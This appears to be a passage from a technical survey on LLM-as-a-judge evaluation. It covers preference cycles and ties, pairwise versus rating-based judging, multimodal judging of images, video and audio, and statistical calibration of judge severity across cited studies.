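Some researchers instead record a tie whenever the two orders produce different winners. Wang, Song and colleagues found that ties cause most of the contradictions in their data, as when a judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. One of their remedies adds the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) across both orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, breaking ties by probability or a similar measure cut the share of answer sets with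 a contradiction or a cycle from 15.22% to 4.40%.

### Cyclic preferences

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no positions on a line can represent. This can happen even if the judge applies a sensible rule, such as choosing the answer that is better on two of three criteria. Suppose the answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for depth. A then beats B on accuracy and depth, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and depth.

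Xu and colleagues looked for such cases in 20 systems' answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares answers in pairs. Two models each judged every pair twice in each order. The researchers averaged each model's four probabilities for a pair and checked whether the preferences among three systems were consistent. In one version of the analysis, they treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. The table gives the share of instructions with inconsistent preferences.

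| Three systems compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best one clearly ahead, others close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Best two close, worst clearly behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

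Most of the inconsistencies involve a near-tie, and full cycles are rare. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the systems were close. Asking it to reason first made its choices depend less on position, but the number of instructions with inconsistent judgements rose from 68 to 153 for the three closest systems.

Averaged over all the instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the 20 systems contained no cycles, but they departed slightly from the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers beat GPT-4o's half the time, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's answers would also beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but they did so 72% of the time.

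Such departures matter because AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks compare every system with one fixed baseline. When the researchers used each of the 20 systems as the baseline in turn, only 20% of systems kept the same rank throughout. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model removes the need to choose a baseline. It also brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. With both methods adjusted for answer length, the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, so the two rankings disagreed on the order of 13 of the 190 pairs of systems, down from 17. The gain is modest and requires many more comparisons, but a tournament that matched each new system with only a few opponents of similar strength did almost as well.

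A cycle in the preferences remains after the model is fitted, but the scores don't show it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 comparisons, all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Dubois and colleagues suggest estimating a separate effect for each pair, which would reveal the cycle. For 20 systems, however, this means estimating 190 effects instead of 19 score differences.

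A low average violation rate can also hide how many documents have cycles. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, report average rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for judges of summaries, but 33% to 67% of the source documents had at least one cycle. Some cycles probably result more from close calls than from faulty judges. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ELSPR*, found that human annotators also agreed less on the preferences that produced inconsistencies (34.4%) than on the rest (52.6%).

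### One score for many prompts

A system's score is an average over the prompts on the leaderboard, and the order of two systems may reverse on some of those prompts. X's 60 wins over Y could be 45 on 50 coding prompts and 15 on 50 writing prompts. With 20 coding prompts and 80 writing prompts, the same rates would give X 18 + 24 = 42 wins, and Y would lead. Separate scores for coding and writing would show the reversal, but each would be based on 50 comparisons instead of 100.

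Even when all the prompts are of one kind, the system with the higher score often gives the worse answer. With a score gap of 0.36, the lower-scoring system still wins about four comparisons in ten. The scores can help a developer choose a system, but they are little help in judging which of two answers to a particular prompt is better.

### Pairwise against pointwise judging

Direct comparison can reveal differences that separate ratings miss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. Its ratings out of 100 tied on 59.8% of the pairs, partly because it used only about 20 different values, while its direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. Counting a tie as half right, the ratings agreed with the reference labels 60.5% of the time and the direct comparisons 80.6%. Where the ratings tied but the reference labels differed, direct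 comparison was right 78.5% of the time.

Pairwise comparison doesn't always beat rating. In the same paper, comparing all pairs did worse than rating when the task was to choose the best of four answers within a fixed token budget. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two methods in how well they agreed with people. Many judges gave every reply the same rating, which made all their pairs ties. But Qwen 2.5 72B's coherence ratings did vary, and they agreed with people better than its direct comparisons did, with a kappa of 0.353 against 0.245.

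Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues more broadly that judges are better at ordering answers than at measuring their quality. The main evidence comes from 480 responses scored by both GPT-4.1-nano, the judge, and GPT-5, the reference. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.39. But among pairs of responses where the judge's scores differed, the judge and the reference gave the higher score to the same response 73.6% of the time.

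These two results differ less than they appear to. The judge gave 61% of the responses a score of 0.85, so many pairs were tied. Counting each tie as half right lowers the 73.6% to 64.1%. Two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.39 would order about 63% of pairs the same way, so the reanalysis doesn't show that the judge's ordering is more reliable than its scores. It also doesn't test pairwise judging, because the judge had rated each response separately and the pairs combined responses to different prompts.

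Sood ran a smaller check on 49 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt. The judge's scores differed in 26 pairs and favoured the better answer in 22 of them. The judge was right on all 18 pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer, but on only four of the other eight. Sood's argument for reporting win rates is stronger than this evidence, because a result like "X beats Y on 65% of prompts" is easy to interpret and keeps its meaning if the judge's rating scale drifts.

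The main argument against direct comparison is that it amplifies superficial preferences. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on MT-Bench and on LLMBar-Adversarial, where each pair contains one answer that follows the instruction and one that looks good but doesn't follow it. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | MT-Bench, rating | MT-Bench, comparing | Adversarial, rating | Adversarial, comparing |
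|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Pairwise comparison worked better than separate scoring on ordinary answers and worse on adversarial ones, though the strongest judge lost little accuracy. Ties may explain part of the MT-Bench result, because the researchers used printed ratings there and probability-weighted means, which are less likely to tie, on the adversarial pairs. They also read the explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that in 64, the judge had correctly described the worse answer's faults but still chose it. Making GPT-4o-mini assess each answer separately before comparing them raised its adversarial accuracy to 78.1% but lowered its MT-Bench accuracy to 64.1%.

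In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer that a judge had rejected and had another model make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. This reversed about 35% of preferences from direct comparison but only 9% of those from ratings. The four judges were open models from 2024. A reversal isn't always an error, since the original preference may have been wrong. In a clearer second test, both answers followed every formatting instruction and the judges had to consider nothing else, so the answers should have tied. Ratings produced ties on 85% to 93% of pairs, but direct comparisons did so on only 2% to 7%.

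A forced choice can also look more decisive than it is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small GPT models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. Their average ratings of the paired answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The judges still picked winners, but on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority for that pair.

Direct comparison thus makes a judge more sensitive to small differences in quality or tone, though tone often matters little when ranking whole systems. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, compare answers on five benchmarks without seeing the known solutions. On four of them, the resulting Bradley–Terry ranking ordered only 6% to 9% of system pairs differently from the accuracy ranking. On the fifth, SimpleQA, it ordered 20% differently, compared with 38% when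 the same judge was asked whether each answer was correct. Pairwise comparison worked even though almost 60% of the comparisons were between two right answers or two wrong ones. Adjusting for style changed the rankings little.

That result may not hold if developers tune their systems to please the judge. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked systems more assertive, those systems rose sharply in the pairwise ranking and less in the ranking from ratings. Pairwise judging therefore seems better for ranking systems that nobody has tuned this way. Ratings are safer where tone could mislead the judge. They are also needed for setting a pass mark, because an answer can win a comparison without being good enough.

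Ratings also take fewer calls to the judge. For each prompt, rating 20 systems takes 20 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 380. Remeli and Hardt needed only about 20% to 30% of the possible pairs on their two largest benchmarks, which narrows the difference.

### Preference arenas for images, video and speech

Chatbot Arena is a preference arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed systems and vote for one. Arenas for generated images, video and speech work in much the same way. Two systems receive the same prompt, a voter chooses between the results, and a Bradley–Terry or Elo calculation turns the votes into scores. The calculation uses only which system won and which lost, so it is the same for every medium.

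The medium affects how order effects arise. Two images can appear side by side, but a listener has to hear one speech clip before the other, so a speech arena needs to vary which clip plays first.

A score of 1,100 in an image arena has no relation to a score of 1,100 in a speech arena. A system that generates both images and speech can't link the two scales, because it may be much better at one than the other.

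Arena scores average over voters as well as prompts. If model X's images beat model Y's 60% of the time, every voter may slightly prefer X's, or 60% of voters may always prefer X's visual style while the other 40% always prefer Y's.

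## Scoring images, video and audio

Arena scores for images and sound come from human voters. To replace the voters with an LLM judge, an analyst has to decide how to present the image or sound to the model, and each method misses different faults. Suppose someone asks a video generator for a cat yawning on a sofa, with a car horn that starts as the cat yawns. The analyst can give the judge the clip itself, give it another model's description of the clip, or ask a list of questions about the clip and combine the answers.

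The analyst also has to decide which properties to score, because an output can have good visual quality without matching the request. If the request was for a cat, for example, a sharp clip of a dog looks good but shows the wrong animal. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025) trained one model on human ratings of both properties but kept the two scores separate.

### Judging the media directly

A multimodal judge converts patches of an image and segments of audio into lists of numbers, then processes them together with its written instructions. This keeps more information than the other methods, but the judge usually receives only a sample of a video's frames and may not use everything it receives.

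Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-Omni, describe the visuals and sound in 500 video clips. Half of the clips had a soundtrack taken from a different video. The descriptions scored 60% for capturing the sound of the normal clips but 23% for the altered ones. The model had still encoded the sounds, because when the researchers decoded its internal audio representations into words, those words scored 61%. Blocking the picture from the model's deeper layers made its descriptions of the sound more accurate.

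A judge that infers sounds from the picture might report a horn because a car is visible. This is a serious problem because a mismatch between sound and picture is one of the faults the judge should catch. *AVENUE* (Kim, Jang and Yoo, 2026), a benchmark for editing video with sound, reduces the risk by giving the judge only the sound when an edit concerns only the sound. This doesn't help when the judge has to assess whether sound and picture match.

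### Judging a description

*TIT-Score* (2025) has a model describe a generated image, then measures how close the description is to the original prompt. In 66.4% of 12,832 image pairs, the method picked the image that people preferred. Its ranking of image generators had a rank correlation of 0.929 with the human ranking. As with translation errors, mistakes on individual images largely average out over many images.

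A description leaves out whatever its writer didn't think worth mentioning. For example, "A cat yawns on a sofa and a car horn sounds" doesn't show whether the horn started at the right moment. Transcripts of speech lose even more. Radwan, Emmanouilidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SONIC-O1* that speech conveys emotion, emphasis and hesitation, and criticise video benchmarks that replace the sound with subtitles. If a user asks how to pronounce "crochet", a transcript of the answer will probably read "crochet" even if the voice mispronounces it.

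This method lets a person read the description and see exactly what the judge had to work with. It also works well when the output is already text. Selvakumar and colleagues used a text-only judge to compare their model's descriptions with human captions, and its scores for the sound had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human scores.

### Asking separate questions

TIFA, an early question-based method, has a language model turn the prompt into questions about the image. A vision model answers them, and the score is the share of correct answers. Like a rubric, the individual answers show which parts of the prompt the image failed to meet.

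Splitting a prompt can lose the relations between its parts. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) tried the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". A later question-based method produced the questions "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". An image with the two moods swapped could pass both.

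Checking whether an image contains everything mentioned in the prompt can favour the wrong image when the prompt uses a figure of speech. If the prompt describes a lawyer as a shark in the courtroom, checking for a shark would favour a picture of an actual shark over one of a human lawyer. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) studies such prompts and uses four multiple-choice questions to judge the images, including whether the intended subject is visible and whether the image avoids showing the metaphor literally.

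How the analyst combines the answers matters too. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports results on GenEval 2, a recent image benchmark, as both an arithmetic and a geometric mean of the answers. The geometric mean multiplies n probabilities and takes the nth root, so one low value pulls it down sharply. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities of "yes" for two versions of the cat clip:

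| Question | Clip 1 | Clip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a cat on a sofa? | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Does it yawn? | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Does a car horn sound? | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Does the horn start as the cat yawns? | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic mean favours clip 1 and the geometric mean favours clip 2. The geometric mean suits a user who would reject a clip with any part missing, and the arithmetic mean suits one who would accept a clip that meets most of the request.

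### VQAScore

Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore as an alternative to splitting the prompt. It asks a vision model one question about the whole image and uses the probability of a "yes":

VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.")

CLIPScore, the main metric VQAScore was meant to replace, computes one embedding for the image and one for the prompt, then measures the angle between them. This method often ignores word order, so "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" get similar scores. On Winoground, a test that requires matching two images with two similar captions, CLIPScore got every match right on 7.8% of items, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people. Lin and colleagues report that VQAScore did two to five times as well as baselines like CLIPScore on Winoground and a similar test.

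VQAScore measures the model's confidence that an image fits the whole description, not how much of the description it fits. If an image shows five of six requested objects, the correct answer is "no", so a perfect judge would score it close to 0, like a blank image. Longer prompts give an image more ways to fail, so scores are hard to compare between prompts.

The original version now looks dated. *TIIF-Bench* (2025) found that it scored different image generators very similarly. In TIT-Score's comparison, VQAScore and people had the same top three generators, but VQAScore ranked Kolors 2.1 twelfth, while people ranked it fourth. In *DynEval*'s (2026) tests on sets of generated images, GenEval 2's evaluator beat VQAScore on all eight reported measures, by 0.09 to 0.27.

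VQAScore's question has stayed in use longer than the model that originally answered it. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) computed VQAScore with GPT-4o and found that it separated generators better and came closer to human impressions. *DEPICT* (2026) still uses Lin and colleagues' exact question for one part of its score. The rest comes from smaller questions, each answered once from the image and once from the prompt to check whether the answers agree. Many of the newest commercial models no longer return token probabilities, so analysts may not be able to compute VQAScore directly with them.

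### Q-Align and its successors

VQAScore measures whether an image matches its prompt. For visual quality, many researchers use a formula from Q-Align, whose developers summarise it in *AIS 2024 Challenge on Video Quality Assessment of User-Generated Content* (2024). They trained a model to complete sentences such as "The quality of the video is good", using five standard words from telecommunications testing. To score a new image or video, the method takes the model's probabilities for those words, rescales them to sum to 1 and computes a weighted mean:

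score = 1 × P(bad) + 2 × P(poor) + 3 × P(fair) + 4 × P(good) + 5 × P(excellent)

This is the probability-weighted mean used for text judges, with words instead of digits. *Q-SiT* (2025) argues that words suit these models because they learned to write as people do.

The formula assumes equal steps between the words. Research on listening tests suggests that people don't perceive the words as equally spaced and that the spacing may vary by language (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023, *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*). The vocabulary also limits how fine the scale can be. It is hard, for example, to find a word between "poor" and "bad" (*Next Token Is Enough*, 2025).

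Q-Align's training labels also lose information. The method divides the range of human ratings into five equal intervals and labels each with a word. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average rating of 4.15 becomes "good" and one of 4.30 becomes "excellent", so a difference of 0.15 becomes a full level. *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (2025) instead spreads each label over several words. For example, a label of 70% "good" and 30% "excellent" averages exactly 4.3. The paper reports that Q-Align's single-word labels had 10 to 35 times as much rounding error as its own.

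Other successors change more of the method. *Revisiting MLLM Based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) adds new tokens that stand for scores, along with a regression module that produces a number. With the new tokens, the model often assigned some probability to tokens that weren't scores, a problem that was mostly absent with ordinary words. *Enhancing Image Quality Assessment Ability of LMMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses the weighted mean, but first shows the judge reference images of similar content and different quality to compare with the new image.

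### Fine detail, frames and timing

A serious fault in an image can be very small. A judge that recognises the overall scene may still miss a wrong digit in a chart, or count five eggs without checking that three are white and two are brown, as the prompt asked. DynEval reports that older image benchmarks often gave high scores to distorted images that people rated poorly.

Edited images add another difficulty, because the judge has to notice what should have stayed the same. Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026), in *Modality Maturity Index*, examined a small sample of outputs that a judge had accepted and people had rejected. Most were edited images or videos that didn't keep to the original, even though the judge had the original to compare them with. In AVENUE, the judge receives a description of what each edit should preserve and answers yes-or-no questions about it. But a system can score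 well on preservation by changing very little. One editor, AvED, scored highest for leaving the sound alone when it should (97.5 out of 100) but lowest for making requested changes to the sound (64.1).

Video adds motion, and the number of sampled frames limits what a judge can detect. If a clip runs at 24 frames per second and the judge receives two frames per second, it gets one frame in every 12. A flicker that lasts for two frames then has only a 2/12, or about 17%, chance of appearing in the sample. Averaging a score over frames also ignores their order. Lin and colleagues extended VQAScore to video this way, so a clip of a cup falling off a table would get the same score if it ran backwards.

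Adding frames doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Omni-Judge*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the Qwen3-Omni model at several frame rates. For video quality, the reasoning version agreed best with people at three frames per second, and higher rates didn't help. The researchers suggest that the model learned from video at low frame rates and can't make full use of more frames.

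Sound carries information in its timing as well as in its words, voice and rhythm, and a judge can get even simple timing wrong. Patel and colleagues' judge described a 30-second recording as 20 seconds long. In a small pilot, Kim and colleagues tested edits such as adding a horn at the moment a cat yawns. With one pair of editing tools, edits to the sound scored 87.0 out of 100 for content but only 24.6 for timing. The tools may have added the right sounds at the wrong times, but the judge may also be responsible for some of the low timing scores. AVENUE's main judge is Qwen3-Omni, which Liang and colleagues found to be poor at judging whether sound and picture are synchronised.

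### Agreement with people by medium

Patel and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between media. They gave three models tools for generating images, audio and video. People and a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, both assessed 1,499 outputs. People marked each output correct or incorrect without seeing a rubric. The judge checked each output against human-written criteria, and the output counted as correct only if it met all of them.

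The table includes Scott's π, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but assumes that the two raters use each label at the same rate as each other. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Medium | Outputs | Agreement | Scott's π | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 519 | 70.9% | 0.34 | 56% |
| Image | 415 | 66.5% | 0.28 | 53% |
| Audio | 284 | 73.6% | 0.45 | 52% |
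| Video | 281 | 74.4% | 0.31 | 63% |
| All | 1,499 | 70.8% | 0.41 | 51% |

Video has the highest raw agreement, but much of it is expected by chance. Chance agreement is 63% because about three quarters of all the video verdicts were the same. After correcting for chance, audio is clearly ahead and video is close to images and text. The overall π of 0.41 also overstates agreement within the four media, which averages only about 0.34. The pooled figure is higher because the share of correct outputs varies by medium and the judge's verdicts partly follow that variation.

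The audio result is mainly about synthetic speech, because the audio tool was a text-to-speech model. It shows that a 2026 judge can often identify whether a spoken answer is correct, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the judge can distinguish a warm voice from a flat one. The judge also belongs to the same model family as many of the systems it graded, and Patel and colleagues warn that it may have favoured those systems.

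AVENUE shows how much agreement is possible. Thirteen people ranked the results of several editing systems for 60 edits, which gave 260 pairs to compare. The table shows how often each judge agreed with individual people and with the majority of 12 of them, and how closely its rankings followed the combined human ranking. The human column gives the same figures for one person compared with the others.

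| Measure | Human | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with individuals | 71.1% | 67.0% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Agreement with majority | 79.2% | 72.5% | 73.6% | 64.8% |
| Kendall correlation of rankings | 0.546 | 0.353 | 0.440 | 0.092 |

In the first row, Qwen3-Omni does almost as well as a person, but that standard is easy to approach because individual people often disagree. Measured against the majority, the gap grows from 4 points to almost 7. Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than Qwen3-Omni on the last two measures, so which judge is best depends on the statistic. The figures also exclude pairs on which the judge didn't settle on a winner, which are probably the hardest.

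Liang and colleagues found much weaker agreement on individual clips. They generated videos with sound from 300 prompts, using both Sora 2 and Veo 3, and had six doctoral students rate them from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Qwen3-Omni then rated the same clips. These are some of its rank correlations with the human ratings:

| Quality | Sora 2 | Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound matches the prompt | 0.345 | 0.259 |
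| Sound, picture and prompt fit together | 0.151 | 0.223 |
| Sound and picture are synchronised | 0.156 | 0.050 |
| Video quality | 0.021 | −0.042 |

The human ratings may explain part of the weakness. Every published human average is a whole number divided by 300, which suggests that each clip received only one rating per quality, and a single person's rating is noisy. The averages for video quality were 4.32 and 4.49 out of 5, so there was little variation for the judge to predict. Still, specialised tools did better in places. For example, Synchformer, which detects whether sound and picture are synchronised, reached 0.220 and 0.286.

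*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on real office tasks, reports the weakest result for visual work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged text outputs as text and visual outputs, such as slides, web pages and spreadsheets, from screenshots. Its scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.79 on 24 text outputs and −0.26 on 24 visual outputs. With so few items, the approximate 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.56 to 0.91 for text and −0.61 to 0.17 for visual work. The judge's visual scores may therefore be unrelated to human scores rather than inversely related, but they are very unlikely to agree with human scores as well as its text scores do.

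Adding a second judge would not have revealed Sonnet's disagreement with people. GPT-5.4's scores for the visual outputs had a rank correlation of 0.87 with Sonnet's across 1,428 cases.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because current judges seem better at recognising what an image, video or recording contains than at grading how well it is made. Patel and colleagues' criteria mostly concern content, such as whether a video shows several crochet patterns, while Zhong and colleagues' judge had to grade how good a document was. Liang and colleagues' judge also did better at assessing whether the sound matched the prompt than at assessing how good the video looked.

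### Mean opinion scores and the range of a test

Even a score that agreed perfectly with human ratings would have no fixed meaning, because people rate an item differently depending on the other items in the test. Speech researchers have studied this effect in the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings, usually on a scale from 1 to 5.

Cooper and Yamagishi took recordings from an earlier listening test of 187 speech sources, mostly synthesis systems, and ran new tests using only the top 50%, 25%, 12% and 6% of sources. In the original test, no clip from the best 11 sources received a 1. When new listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and one system's average fell by 1.28 points. Listeners had partly stretched their ratings to fill the scale, an effect known as range-equalising bias, but high ratings remained more common than low ones.

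In the latent-score model, this is a shift in the cutpoints. Suppose a clip has a latent score of 2 and the cutpoints are −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, as in the earlier example, which gives an average rating of 4.0. If hearing only excellent clips makes listeners stricter and raises every cutpoint by 1.5, the same clip's average drops to about 3.15.

The same thing may have happened as speech synthesis improved. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the Tacotron 2 system had a mean opinion score of 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The listeners, sentences and training data also changed, so the bias can't explain the whole drop, but a score of 4 clearly meant different things in different tests.

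A narrow test separates good systems better than a broad one. Among the 55 pairs of the top 11 sources, the original test found only two significant differences, while a test of those 11 alone found 25. The rank correlation between the two tests was only 0.31, so most of the original order among the best sources was probably noise.

Some listening tests include fixed reference clips to help listeners use the scale consistently. Cooper and Yamagishi cite earlier work showing that ratings still depend on how many good and bad clips the test contains. *ODAQ* (2024), a set of audio quality ratings, comes from such a test, with a scale from 0 to 100. Its listeners tended to avoid the extremes, though people can do this and still spread their ratings over most of a scale. Average scores also differed between the two laboratories that ran the test.

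An LLM judge that sees only one clip at a time shouldn't stretch its ratings in this way, but it could still inherit the effect from its training. If it learned from ratings collected in 2018, a predicted 4.5 may only mean that the clip would have impressed listeners at the time.

### Can scores be compared across media?

Zhong and colleagues' audit offers a direct test, because one judge and human raters scored both text and visual work on the same scale. These are the average scores, from 0 to 1:

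| Rater | Text | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.476 | 0.666 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.504 | 0.492 |

On average, the judge scored the text and visual outputs about equally, but people thought the visual outputs were much better. A developer who relied on the judge could spend months improving visual outputs that people already preferred.

The same problem could distort the benchmark's main results. Across all 852 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.813 on text and 0.642 on visual work. In the audit, the judge's average was 0.028 too high for text and 0.174 too low for visual work. Adjusting GPT-5.5's scores by those amounts gives 0.785 for text and 0.816 for visual work, which removes its apparent weakness on visual tasks. This is only a rough check, since each adjustment comes from 24 items. The error also may not be constant, because Zhong and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that judges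 inflated scores for spreadsheets and presentations, the opposite of what the audit found for visual work overall.

Liang and colleagues' results show a similar problem within a single clip. For Sora 2, people gave an average of 3.82 for how well the sound matched the prompt and 3.41 for how well it was synchronised with the picture. The judge scored the first too low, at 2.52, and the second too high, at 4.37, which reversed their order. The judge did better when comparing the two generators on the same quality. It agreed with people on which generator scored higher on average for seven of the nine qualities, though many of the differences were small.

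One study seems to point the other way. Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, had three people and Gemini 3 Pro rate three models' answers to 280 tasks from 0 to 5. Averaging over the three models gives these scores:

| Material in the task | Human average | Judge average |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Audio | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| Video | 3.47 | 3.57 |
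| Image | 2.89 | 2.83 |

The judge's averages are within about 0.1 of the human averages for every medium. But the images and sounds were part of the questions, and every answer was text. The judge also had the correct answers, so it had much less to decide than a judge of a generated picture does. The study shows that a judge can apply one scale consistently when the outputs are all the same kind and have known answers.

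Even here, the averages don't show which medium the models handle best, because the tasks differed. The text tasks included programming, mathematics and graduate-level science questions, while the audio tasks included captioning sounds and identifying musical styles. Shih and colleagues suggest that the higher audio and video scores may reflect fairly mature abilities in those media, but Gemini 2.5, the strongest of the three models, received its highest human average on text, at 4.18.

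Even if a judge's average scores matched human averages, its scores for different media might not be comparable. People may have rated the office slides more leniently than the office reports because they expected less of them, just as listeners expect more of each voice when all the voices are good. A more direct test would use requests that call for two media, such as a written recipe with a cooking video, and ask people which part served them better.

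## Putting scores from different judges on one scale

Two judges can rank outputs identically and still give scores that can't be compared. For example, a strict judge might rate a set of legal summaries from 1 to 5, while another puts them in the same order but rates them from 5 to 9. This matters most when different judges score different outputs. If a strict judge gives system X an average of 3 and a lenient judge gives system Y an average of 4, Y may be better, or it may only have had the more lenient judge.

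### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam boards have the same problem when different examiners mark different essays. A standard solution is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, apply it to judges of summaries:

log(P(rating k + 1) / P(rating k)) = output quality − judge severity − dimension difficulty − threshold k

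Dimension difficulty is how hard it is to earn high ratings on a dimension such as coherence, regardless of the judge. Threshold k is the extra difficulty of moving from rating k to the next one. Like the ordered logit model, this model assumes a latent quality scale, but it compares neighbouring ratings instead of using cutpoints.

Suppose an output has a quality of 1.5, the dimension has a difficulty of 0.5 and the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A lenient judge has a severity of −1 and a strict judge has a severity of 1. For the strict judge, the log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 1.5, so a 2 is e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as likely as a 1. Working out the other steps in the same way, and scaling the results to sum to 1, gives these probabilities:

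| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 4.48 |
| Strict | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

A better output, with a quality of 2.5, would average 4.79 from the lenient judge and 3.87 from the strict one. The lenient judge's average rises by only 0.31 because it was already near the top of the scale, while the strict judge's rises by 0.87. Adding a fixed number of points to the strict judge's ratings therefore wouldn't make them match the lenient judge's, even though the two judges are always 2 units apart on the latent scale.

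The model can separate severity from quality only if the judges score some of the same outputs. If the lenient judge scored only X's answers and the strict judge only Y's, raising X's quality and the lenient judge's severity by the same amount would leave every probability unchanged. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) fixes the latent scale's zero and unit by assuming that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the outputs. Separate analyses are then comparable only if their outputs have about the same average quality and spread in quality.

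The basic model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes may be unrealistic. Modelling a judge whose scores respond only weakly to quality requires a more general version, which has a consistency parameter for each rater as well as a severity parameter.

### An audit of 12 judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much judges' severity varies in practice. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, with each judge scoring every essay three times. All but one also scored 1,400 English student essays. Because people wrote the essays, the results may not carry over fully to judges of AI outputs.

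The Portuguese essays had a maximum of 1,000 points. The judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, a spread of 219 points, but their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. These are five of the judges, with positive numbers meaning more lenient than people:

| Judge | Difference from people, Portuguese (points) | Correlation with people, Portuguese | Difference from people, English (% of score range) |
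|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

Two trained people scored each English essay, and their average scores differed by about 1% of the score range. The eleven LLM judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the range, depending on the set of essays. The standard deviation of the judges' averages was 8 to 15 times that of the people's. Standard deviations are the fairer comparison because eleven judges are more likely than two people to include an extreme one, which widens the span.

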